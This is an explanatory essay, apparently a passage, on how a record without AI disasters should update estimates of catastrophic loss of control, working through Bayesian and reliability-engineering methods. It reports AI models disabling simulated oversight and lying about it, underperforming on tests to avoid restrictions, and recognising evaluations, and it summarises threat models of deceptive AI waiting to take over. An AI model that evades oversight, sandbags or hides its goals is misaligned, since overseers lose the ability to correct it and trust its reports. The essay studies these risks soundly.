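# Evidence about AI disasters that have not happened, and the case for pausing AI development

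## Estimating the risk of an event that has not happened

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A general-purpose system can write, program, translate and operate a computer, whereas older systems each did one job. No frontier system has caused a catastrophe. Some experts think one could, with results as bad as human extinction, and some of them want to slow or halt development. Other experts find such outcomes implausible. Policymakers have little evidence for judging between these views. A halt would be costly, and without past disasters they cannot estimate the risk from how often disasters occur, as insurers and aviation regulators normally do.

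The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, describes an "evidence dilemma" that arises because AI systems change quickly and evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Acting early may entrench rules that are ineffective or harmful, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The years without a catastrophe are also evidence of some kind, and much of the disagreement is about how much weight to give them.

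### What would count as the event

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted against its developers' intentions in the real world. Loss of control is a narrower term for a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's effective control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. A catastrophic loss of control causes vast and lasting harm, up to human extinction. In a limited one, people manage to contain the system, perhaps after some harm.

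Researchers and lawmakers define AI disasters differently. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, draws on 130 earlier works. It sorts their scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but less economic damage than US agencies use to mark a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain. "Strict" loss of control means extinction.

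The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill of September 2025, uses a much broader definition. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) summarises it as covering any system that behaves contrary to human instruction or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, this makes loss of control an everyday occurrence. Events in Apollo Research's strict category, however, could never appear in anyone's records. The claim that loss of control "has not happened yet" is therefore true of the catastrophic form but probably false under the bill's definition.

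As of December 2026, nobody has observed a catastrophic loss of control over an AI system. Bengio and colleagues report that in laboratory experiments, models have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about doing so. In 2026, Anthropic, Google and Meta each acknowledged that their models had entered real companies' computer systems during security tests. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, but their evidence stops before December 2025, and models have become more capable since.

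### Probability as degree of belief

The probability that a coin lands heads or that a type of aircraft engine fails can be the frequency of that outcome in a long series of trials. An event that would happen at most once has no such series, so people usually treat its probability as a degree of belief, meaning how confident a person is that something is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* links this confidence to betting: someone who is 20% confident in a statement should be willing to pay up to $20 for a ticket that pays $100 if the statement is true.

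The betting picture also gives a reason why degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. By the rule above, a person who is 75% confident that something will happen and 30% confident that it will not would pay $75 for one ticket and $30 for the other, then collect $100 on whichever won, losing $5 either way. Betting is an imperfect guide to confidence, since someone who hates gambling may turn down a good bet without being any less confident, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. But it is hard to reject the requirement the picture supports, that a person's confidence in a statement and in its denial add up to 100%.

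Degrees of belief should also respond to evidence, and Bayes' rule prescribes how. The probability of a hypothesis before a piece of evidence is its prior; the probability afterwards is its posterior. To get the posterior, multiply the prior by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, then divide by the overall probability of the evidence. With H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

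P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

The vertical bar means "given". The expression in square brackets is the overall probability of E, found by adding the probabilities of the two ways E could come about.

### What silence is worth

Let H be the hypothesis that continued use of a certain kind of AI system would eventually end in a catastrophic loss of control. Suppose someone's prior for H is 20%, and assume for simplicity that these systems never cause an incident if H is false. The systems have been in use for some years and nobody has seen an incident. What probability should that person now give H?

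Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely possibilities, and the systems are dangerous in 200 of them and safe in 800. If a dangerous system had a 90% chance of causing a visible incident by now, 180 of the 200 dangerous possibilities contain an incident. Since none has happened, those 180 are ruled out. That leaves 20 dangerous possibilities among 820, so the probability that the systems are dangerous falls from 20% to about 2.4%. If the chance of a visible incident was only 10%, the lack of one rules out just 20 dangerous possibilities. That leaves 180 among 980, and the probability is still about 18%.

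The same prior and the same silence therefore give a probability more than seven times as high in one case as in the other. The difference comes entirely from the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. A safe system is certain to stay silent, so the ratio for silence is 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. A ratio of 1 would leave the prior unchanged. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the updated odds. A prior of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying by 0.1 gives 1 to 40, which is 2.4% again.

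| Chance that a dangerous system would have caused a visible incident by now | Likelihood ratio of silence | Estimate after silence, from a prior of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 19.8% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 18.4% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 11.1% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.2% |

Absence of evidence is therefore evidence of absence, contrary to the old saying, though it is not proof. Its strength depends on how likely one was to see something if it were there. Apollo Research argues that anyone who vouches for the safety of an advanced system must do so in advance, and cannot infer it from a lack of incidents alone. The table partly supports this, since no entry in the last column reaches zero, but it does not support the stronger view that a record without incidents is no evidence of safety.

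For the public to learn of the danger, it would have had to show itself within the period, someone would have had to notice it and trace it to an AI system, and that person would have had to tell the public. If each of these steps had a 70% chance of success given the one before, the chance of a visible incident would be only about 34%, and the absence of one would lower the estimate from 20% to about 14%. There are reasons to doubt each step. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that people may be unable to detect or attribute the most severe incidents after a system's release. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers keep much of what they know about their systems to themselves. Barrett and colleagues describe a form of the danger in which people gradually stop exercising real oversight over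 AI systems. That form might produce no single event to report.

Apollo Research adds a condition it calls "suspended" loss of control. A highly capable system already has enough access and permissions that one malfunction could cause a disaster, but none has happened, either because the safeguards are holding or because the triggering circumstances have not arisen. From outside, such a world looks the same as a safe one. If most dangerous worlds are like this for most of their history, the upper rows of the table are the realistic ones. That premise is a conjecture about how AI systems fail, and someone who expects dangerous systems to make mistakes early and often can reasonably start from a lower row.

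*When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* (Brewer, 2024) objects to what it calls the Probabilistic View, the idea that missing evidence counts against a hypothesis when finding the evidence was highly expected. Brewer argues that geologists and others who study the distant past use missing evidence all the time, although they rarely have a high expectation of finding any. On Brewer's account, appeals to missing evidence are valuable because they help researchers structure their investigation of auxiliary hypotheses. Bayes' rule itself doesn't require a high expectation, since any expectation above zero is enough to change the hypothesis's probability slightly. But Brewer's advice applies well to AI, where the auxiliary hypothesis most in need of study is that a dangerous system would have shown signs of being dangerous by now.

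Weak evidence also leaves people roughly where they started. If a real danger would have had a 10% chance of producing a visible incident, seeing none lowers a prior of 50% to about 47% and a prior of 1% to 0.9%. Bayes' rule does not determine the prior, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have long disagreed about whether anything does beyond the requirement that a person's beliefs fit together. A review of the research can't supply the number either. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible". They state that the phrase describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability.

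### Why calm and trouble cannot both raise the estimate

Systems that pose no risk of catastrophe still cause incidents, as any software does, so it is unrealistic to assume that a safe system never causes one. Suppose instead that a dangerous system would have caused a visible incident by now with probability 60%, and a safe one with probability 30%. An incident is then twice as likely if the system is dangerous, so seeing one doubles the odds of danger from 1:4 to 1:2 and raises the estimate from 20% to 33%. Seeing no incident lowers the estimate from 20% to 12.5%.

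These two results have a fixed relation to each other. Before the evidence comes in, the chance of an incident is 36% (12% from dangerous systems and 24% from safe ones) and the chance of silence is 64%. Weight each possible posterior by its chance, and 0.36 × 33.3% + 0.64 × 12.5% comes to 20%, which is the prior. This holds whatever the numbers. Yudkowsky (2007), in an essay titled *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gives the general form:

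P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The prior estimate of the danger is a weighted average of the estimates one would hold after an incident and after no incident, so it must lie between them. Anyone who would raise their estimate after an incident must therefore lower it, even if only slightly, when no incident occurs.

An incident and the absence of one need not change the estimate by the same amount. In the earlier case, a safe system never causes an incident and a dangerous one does so with probability 10%. An incident had a 2% chance of occurring and would have raised the estimated probability that the system is dangerous from 20% to 100%. The absence of an incident had a 98% chance and lowers the estimate to 18.4%. A person who reasons correctly about a danger that rarely causes incidents will therefore usually make small downward corrections and occasionally a large upward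 one, which does not mean that the earlier corrections were mistakes.

Yudkowsky illustrates a violation of the rule with an example from Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. A bad life counted as proof of the accused woman's guilt, and so did a good one, because witches were thought to take care to seem virtuous. An argument about AI can break the rule in the same way if it treats a model's misbehavior as proof that the model is dangerous and its good behavior as proof that it is hiding something.

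That argument is partly right, because silence can make a concealed danger more probable. Suppose the 20% is split equally between a clumsy danger, which would have caused an incident with probability 90%, and a concealed danger, which would cause none before the catastrophe. Assume, as before, that safe systems cause no incidents. After a period without incidents, the probability of the clumsy danger falls from 10% to about 1%, while that of the concealed danger rises from 10% to about 11%. But the total falls from 20% to about 12%, because most of the probability the clumsy danger loses goes to the systems being safe. Anyone who reasons this way must also accept that an incident would have been evidence against a concealed danger.

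A strong suspicion that AI systems are concealing dangerous capabilities needs evidence beyond the absence of warning signs, and some exists. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and that in some experiments models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Observations like these enter the risk calculation through the estimate of how likely a dangerous system was to show warning signs.

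People can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still disagree about its inputs. They may dispute how likely a dangerous system was to have become apparent by now, what the incidents on record add, where the prior should come from when nothing of the kind has ever happened, and whether expert forecasts deserve trust. No plausible record will bring the estimate to zero, so people also have to decide how high it must be before a government should act. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues hold that even a 5% chance of the worst case should be enough to make the risk a security priority, a claim that depends as much on the stakes as on the odds.

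## What a record without failures can show

Suppose an AI system has done a job 1,000 times without failing. Dividing failures by trials gives a failure rate of zero, which is wrong for any system that could fail. Surgeons have the same problem with a new operation that has not yet killed a patient, as do engineers with a flight-control computer that has not yet crashed an aircraft. There are several ways to draw a conclusion about the failure rate from such a record. For 1,000 trials without a failure, three well-known methods give figures ranging from 3 in 1,000 down to 1 in a million.

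### Three answers from the same thousand trials

One approach is to rule out failure rates that would have made a clean record very unlikely. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) for small p. That chance falls to about 5% when np is 3, so failure rates above 3/n are unlikely to produce such a record. After 1,000 clean trials, this bound is 0.3%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure.

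The bound is an upper limit, not a best guess. It also doesn't mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.3%, because such a probability requires a prior and the rule uses none. Drug regulators require companies to apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can overstate how often those side effects occur. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the overestimate grows when people combine several bounds. If a machine has ten parts and each has come through 1,000 trials without failing, adding the ten bounds gives a failure rate of 3% for the machine. But if every part really had a failure rate of 0.3%, the chance of seeing no failures in any of them would be about one in ten trillion.

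Pierre-Simon Laplace's eighteenth-century rule of succession uses a prior that treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. We can model the system's success rate as a random number between 0 and 1, and each trial as another random number that counts as a success if it is lower than the first. The system succeeds n times in a row if the first number is the highest of n + 1 numbers, which has a chance of 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + 1 successes in a row is likewise 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second chance by the first gives the chance of another success after n successes, (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the chance of a failure is 1/(n + 2). After 1,000 trials without a failure, that is 1 in 1,002, or about 0.1%.

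Laplace's prior is an odd choice for a system built to work. It implies a 50% chance of failure on the first trial and zero probability that the system never fails. As a result, it supports little confidence about long stretches of future operation. After 1,000 successes, the chance that the next 1,001 trials will all succeed is one half. In 1847 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, noted that if 100 cases have all gone one way, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all doing the same. He called this "at variance with all our notions".

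*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes a remedy that Haldane, a British scientist, proposed in 1932. He put half of the prior probability on "it never fails" and, like Laplace, spread the rest evenly over all possible failure rates. A system that never fails is certain to produce n successes, while under Laplace's prior the chance of n successes is 1/(n + 1). After n successes, the odds that the system never fails are therefore n + 1 to 1, and the probability that it can fail has dropped from one half to 1/(n + 2). If it can fail, the chance that it does so on the next trial is also 1/(n + 2). The overall probability of failure on the next trial is the product of the two, 1/(n + 2)², which is about one in a million after 1,000 trials without a failure.

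The choice of one half is arbitrary. With a prior probability w that the system never fails, the chance of failure on the next trial is (1 − w) ÷ [(n + 2)(nw + 1)]. (Haldane's own paper has a slip in this formula, which Wagenmakers and colleagues correct.) For n = 1,000:

| Prior probability that the system never fails | Chance of failure on the next trial |
|---|---|
| 0 (Laplace) | 1 in 1,000 |
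| 0.1% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 11,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 112,000 |
| 50% (Haldane) | 1 in 1 million |
| 90% | 1 in 9 million |

The data are the same in every row, so the prior accounts for the whole difference. There is also no neutral prior to fall back on. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for expressing ignorance, gives 0.05% after 1,000 trials without a failure, half of Laplace's figure. Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting conclusions when nothing has happened yet. They recommend being "candid" rather than "conservative", which means putting all the available information into the prior and looking at the full range of rates that remain plausible. This is good advice for people who have such information, but it helps less where experts disagree about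 the prior by factors of a hundred.

### Why testing alone cannot show a very low failure rate

Even a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure may be far too high. Civil aviation regulators ask for less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) concluded that no method then available could show that a system relying on complex software meets a requirement like this.

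Their argument about testing is a version of Laplace's for a system that runs continuously. If the system fails at an unknown constant rate, and all rates are equally likely beforehand, then after a time T without failure its chance of surviving a further time t is T/(T + t). When t equals T, this is one half. A failure-free year therefore gives even odds of another, about a 91% chance of getting through the next five weeks, and a 9% chance of getting through the next ten years. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require first observing a billion failure-free hours, which is about 114,000 years for one machine, or 114 years for a thousand machines running day and night.

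A strong prior reduces the amount of testing needed, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but who has time to test it for only a thousand. One prior that gives even odds after the test already puts the chance of a million failure-free hours at 46% before it. A thousand hours of testing without a failure raise that chance to 50%.

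They also found that other sources of confidence each help only modestly. Fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In data from one command and control system, the mean time to failure reached 289 units after a total running time 22 times as long. When the mean reached 1,054 units, the total running time was 70 times the mean. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of execution. A developer's track record is also weak evidence on its own. If ten products in a row have met their targets, Laplace's rule still gives a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh will not.

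None of this shows that very reliable software is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini cite American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in 1990. They argue that the builders of such a system would not know they had succeeded until it had been in use for a very long time. Regulators have dealt with this problem in different ways. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not let a plant's safety depend on safety-critical software having a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand. Aviation authorities set no numerical failure rate for software. They required good development practice instead, which Littlewood and Strigini thought gave far less assurance than was needed.

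### Working with only part of a prior

Engineers can seldom defend a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Evidence from past projects may support a more limited claim, such as "I am 80% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000". Conservative Bayesian inference uses such a claim without requiring engineers to invent the rest of the prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to self-driving cars, with deaths per mile as the failure rate.

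The assessor first writes down the few prior claims that the evidence supports. In this case they are a degree of confidence that the car meets its engineering target, and a lower limit on any car's death rate, since even perfect software can't stop a tyre from bursting. Infinitely many complete priors are consistent with those two claims. The assessor then chooses a statement to test, such as "this car is at least as safe as a human driver", and finds the consistent prior that gives it the lowest probability after updating on the observed record by Bayes' rule. The statement is at least that probable under every other consistent prior.

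When there have been no deaths, the worst prior puts all the probability that the car meets the target on a car that only just meets it, since of the cars that meet the target, this one is least likely to produce a clean record. It puts the remaining probability on a car barely worse than a human driver, because that is the failing car hardest to tell apart from one that passes. A much more dangerous car would probably have killed someone by now, so a clean record is strong evidence against it.

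American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a company aims to make a self-driving car 100 times safer than that, and its design and verification work justify 90% confidence that it has succeeded. The odds of success are then 9 to 1 before the car goes on the road. A car that just meets the target would have about a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and a car just worse than human drivers would have about a 47% chance. Multiplying 9 to 1 by the ratio of these chances gives odds of about 19 to 1, so 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

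A widely cited study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had put the requirement at 275 million miles. This figure comes from the rule of three, which here means 3 divided by the human death rate. RAND used classical statistics without a prior, so its "95% confidence" is not a probability that the car is safe. The conservative method sometimes requires more driving than RAND's figure. If the company's prior confidence is only 10%, the requirement rises to 476 million miles. No distance would support a claim that the car is safer than the target, because the prior claims give no reason to believe that.

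A single death greatly increases the miles required. For the stricter claim that the car causes fewer than 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles, with 90% prior confidence in that target, the formula requires about 190 million miles if nobody has died. Zhao and colleagues calculate that one death raises this to 3.9 billion miles. After a death, the worst prior is one in which a car that meets its target is close to perfect. A death would have been almost impossible with such a car, so it is strong evidence that this car misses the target.

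Uncertainty about the details of a prior can greatly increase the number of failure-free trials needed to establish confidence in a system. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider software that acts only on certain occasions, called demands. Under Laplace's prior, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough for 99% confidence that the next 46 will also be failure-free. An assessor who keeps only the probability that Laplace's prior gives to each of three ranges of failure rates, and assumes the worst within each range, needs about 39,000 to 47,000, depending on where the ranges begin and end. Salako and Muhammad also stress that a prior is "worst" only in relation to a particular claim. Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor who uses the worst prior for one question to answer another can be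 too optimistic.

### Cautious early operation

Before a system goes into service, most of the risk may lie in the possibility that its safety case is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give a simple upper bound for the chance of an accident on the next demand:

confidence in the claim × claimed failure rate + doubt about the claim × worst credible failure rate

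Suppose an assessor is 99% confident in a claimed rate of one in a billion, and thinks the rate could be as high as one in a thousand if the claim is wrong. The bound is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. Claiming an even lower rate with the same confidence would make almost no difference.

Operating without failures lowers the bound because it makes the worst cases less plausible. In another of their examples, the assessor is 80% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 missions, but has no idea how unreliable it is otherwise. Before the first mission the bound is 20%, since the system might be certain to fail. It falls to about 1 in 1,200 after 100 clean missions, 1 in 10,000 after 1,000, and 1 in 54,000 after 10,000. With more clean missions it approaches 1 in 100,000 but never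 reaches it.

The same researchers had earlier studied what such a record justifies doing next. Operators often begin with a few machines and expand if nothing goes wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) examines whether a system will get through a limited period ahead without a mishap, rather than whether its failure rate is below some tiny number. The method starts with only one claim, a probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. For the rest, it again assumes the worst, which is a fault that causes mishaps with middling frequency. A fault that caused frequent mishaps would already have caused one, and a very rare one would probably stay hidden throughout the period ahead.

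How far a clean record reaches into the future then depends on the prior. For a fleet of constant size and a required confidence of 95%:

| Prior probability of no dangerous fault | Future operation that one clean year supports |
|---|---|
| 92% | 5 years |
| 82% | 1 year |
| 72% | 6 months |
| 50% | 10 weeks |
| 10% | 2 weeks |

This is much more generous than Littlewood and Strigini's even odds of another equal period without failure, at least for someone who starts with high confidence. A growing fleet, however, reaches the mileage that the record supports sooner. If vehicles are produced at a steady rate, total mileage grows with the square of time, so in the first row a year without mishaps supports only about another year and a half. A single mishap invalidates the argument, because it proves that the system had a fault.

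The result is a serious argument for gradual deployment, but it depends on the basis for the prior confidence. Bishop and colleagues think a high probability of faultlessness is plausible for very simple systems, such as a monitor that brakes when a vehicle approaches an obstacle too fast, but not generally for control functions that rely on machine learning. Even expensive verification can miss serious faults. They note that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. For more complex systems, they suggest a weaker premise, that the failure rate is probably too low to matter over the period in question. They expect this premise to hold for a mass-market self-driving car only over very short periods at first.

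### The assumptions behind the numbers

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same, that it keeps working in the same conditions, that the trials are independent of one another, and that somebody would notice a failure. If all four hold, 1,000 clean trials support the following claims:

| Method | Prior | Claim after 1,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | None | A failure rate above 0.3% would have had less than a 5% chance of producing this record |
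| Laplace's rule | All failure rates equally likely | 0.1% chance of failure on the next trial, and even odds that the next 1,001 are all clean |
| Haldane's rule | 50% that it never fails, otherwise as Laplace | One in a million chance of failure on the next trial, and a 99.95% chance that the next 1,001 are all clean |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | 90% that it never fails, otherwise the worst case | At least a 94% chance that the next 5,000 are all clean |

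If people would notice only half of all failures, 1,000 trials with no observed failures provide only as much evidence as 500 in which every failure would be noticed, and the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.6% instead of 0.3%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a medical guide, advises anyone who reads that a treatment caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that even a deliberately cautious reading of a car's logs can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions if the logs note when the safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm.

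Trials are independent if, once you know the failure rate, knowing the outcome of one doesn't help you predict the next. If 1,000 trials are 50 situations repeated 20 times each with the same result, they count as only 50 trials, and the bound is about 6%. Real operation always has some of this repetition, since one mile of road resembles the mile before it. Salako and Muhammad call independence "only approximate, at best" for a monitor that makes one decision after another. Researchers have extended the conservative method to correlated outcomes, as in Salako and Zhao's *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, and have found that small departures from independence can change the conclusion significantly.

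A change in conditions has a similar effect. If only 100 of the 1,000 trials took place in heavy rain, the record supports an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate in those conditions, regardless of the results in other weather. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of machine-learning components in vehicles, therefore uses a separate failure probability for each type of situation instead of one overall rate.

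Zhao and colleagues calculated how much new testing a system needs after it is changed. Suppose version A of a car has driven the 69 million clean miles in the earlier example, and the company replaces it with version B. If B is certainly no more dangerous than A, A's miles count in full and B needs no further testing. If the company is 99% confident of this, B needs about 19 million clean miles. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than twice what A needed, because the 90% confidence in the engineering target applied to A, and for B the company has only the weaker evidence of its comparison with A. A longer record for A does not always help, because past a certain point it makes the worst case more credible, in which A was almost perfect and B is not. AI developers replace their models with more capable ones every few months, and each time they would have to justify their confidence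 that the new model is no more dangerous than the old one.

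## Why a clean record may say little about more capable systems

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell describes a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and then one day wrings its neck. After 1,000 feedings, Laplace's rule gives a 99.9% chance of another meal, and the estimate is highest on the morning of the slaughter. The arithmetic is correct, but an owner who keeps chickens as pets and one who keeps them for meat both feed them daily until they are fully grown. The meals therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1, and a chicken that reasoned by Bayes' rule would have learned nothing from them about which kind of owner it had.

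Some people think the years without an AI catastrophe are little evidence that more capable systems will be safe. They argue that past systems were too weak to cause a catastrophe, that models may behave well only because they can tell when someone is testing them, or that nobody would be alive to notice if AI had killed everyone. The first two arguments are reasonable, though each has a serious reply. The third is probably wrong, and it would matter little for AI even if it were right.

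### Systems too weak to cause a catastrophe

If a catastrophic loss of control requires capabilities above some threshold, and every system so far has been below it, then nobody should have expected a catastrophe yet, whether or not the current way of building AI is dangerous in the long run. The clean record is about equally likely either way (a likelihood ratio of about 1), so it is almost no evidence about the long-run danger.

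Bengio and colleagues judged that AI lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, which supports this premise up to late 2025. But they added that systems were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. By then, AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In December 2026 the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so it is less safe to assume that the newest systems are also below the threshold.

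Uncertainty about whether systems have crossed the threshold makes a clean record slightly informative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they crossed it some time ago, and that if they did, a dangerous kind of system would have had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe by now. The overall chance that a dangerous kind would have caused one is then 5%, so the clean record has a likelihood ratio of 0.95. It lowers a 20% estimate that the systems are of a dangerous kind to 19.2%.

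Only the time since systems became capable of causing a catastrophe counts toward the record. ChatGPT came out four years ago, but if models became capable of causing a catastrophe two months ago, the relevant record is two months long. People who want to see a long record from such systems before judging the risk would therefore have to run that risk for a long time first.

Not everyone agrees that there is a threshold. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, draws a sharp line between the time when AI is too weak to kill everyone and the time when it would succeed if it tried. The book argues that engineers can test their safety methods only before that line, and that the methods must then work on the first try after it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) see no reason to expect such a line. The three run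 Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They argue that many degrees of power lie between a helpless agent and one that could take over the world. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not wipe out humanity. They expect AI systems to pass through the same middle range, able to resist control in only some circumstances, while people observe the problems and correct them.

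If this is right, a dangerous line of systems would probably cause limited losses of control before a catastrophic one, so whether limited losses have occurred would be good evidence of danger. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a story about people who try to enslave young dragons. However slowly the dragons grow, they will turn on their owners together once they are adults. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. That is fair, but the story does illustrate the point at issue, which is whether a moderately capable system would act on bad goals while people could still stop it. A clumsy system might, but one that could estimate its chances of success would have a reason to wait.

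### How much good behaviour carries over

Even if past systems could not have caused a catastrophe, their good behaviour may still be evidence about their successors if new models inherit it. Barnett and colleagues note that OpenAI's language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They credit ordinary trial and error, in which the company released models, observed problems and fixed them in later versions.

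A simple model shows how much. Suppose someone starts with a 20% estimate that today's systems have a disposition that would be catastrophic in a more capable system. Good behaviour lowers this to 2.4%, as it did in the earlier example with a likelihood ratio of 0.1. Let c be the probability that the next generation simply inherits the disposition of this one. Otherwise its disposition is a fresh draw, with the original 20% chance of being bad. Then:

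estimate for the next generation = c × 2.4% + (1 − c) × 20%

For a system five generations ahead, c⁵ takes the place of c.

| Chance that a generation inherits its predecessor's disposition | Estimate for the next generation | Estimate five generations ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| 90% | 4.2% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 11.2% | 19.5% |
| 10% | 18.2% | 20.0% |

Past behaviour is therefore strong evidence about the next model if inheritance is reliable, but much weaker evidence about a distant successor unless inheritance is very reliable. At the pace of recent releases, five generations may take less than two years. The 20% figure for a fresh draw is too low if greater capability makes bad dispositions more likely, though it may be too high if developers learn from their mistakes when inheritance fails.

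The right value of c depends on why current models behave well. Barnett and colleagues think that training shapes a model's motives quite directly. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network to reduce its errors, acts on every connection, whereas evolution can influence a brain only through the genes. They compare training to raising a child in a culture where everyone considers lending at interest immoral. The child will very probably grow up to think so too. If they are right, c should be high as long as developers keep using similar methods.

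In *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024), Yudkowsky sketches stages of AI development in which good behaviour has a different cause each time. The earliest models are too simple to consider wiping out humanity. Slightly better ones talk about foolish plans to do so until their developers train them to stop. Later models have more coherent goals, and training can still remove some of the bad ones. The next models know what their developers want to see and show it to them. The last kind acts against humanity once it calculates that it will win. Yudkowsky calls this an oversimplification of one way things could go. If it is roughly right, c is low where it matters most, at the step from models that cannot hide their goals to models that can.

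The improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 could mean that developers made their models better, or only that they trained away the problems they could see. Both explanations predict the improvement, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as a comparison of how models act when there are signs that someone is watching and when there are none.

### Models that recognise a test

A new model has no record of real use, so developers test it before release. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. Tests are simpler than real work, and models sometimes find loopholes in them. A model that can tell a test from real use may also behave well because it is being tested.

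Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a set of tools for measuring it, the first sign was anecdotal and came in 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was looking for a sentence hidden in a long text and speculated that someone had put it there as a joke or to check whether the model was paying attention. Researchers have since given nine frontier models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of AI agents at work. Even the best of these models did worse than a simple human baseline, according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026).

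The ability to recognize tests appears to be widespread. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal workings of six models and found that all six represent test prompts differently from ordinary ones. It also cites evidence that the ability grows with a model's size, and describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was probably being tested.

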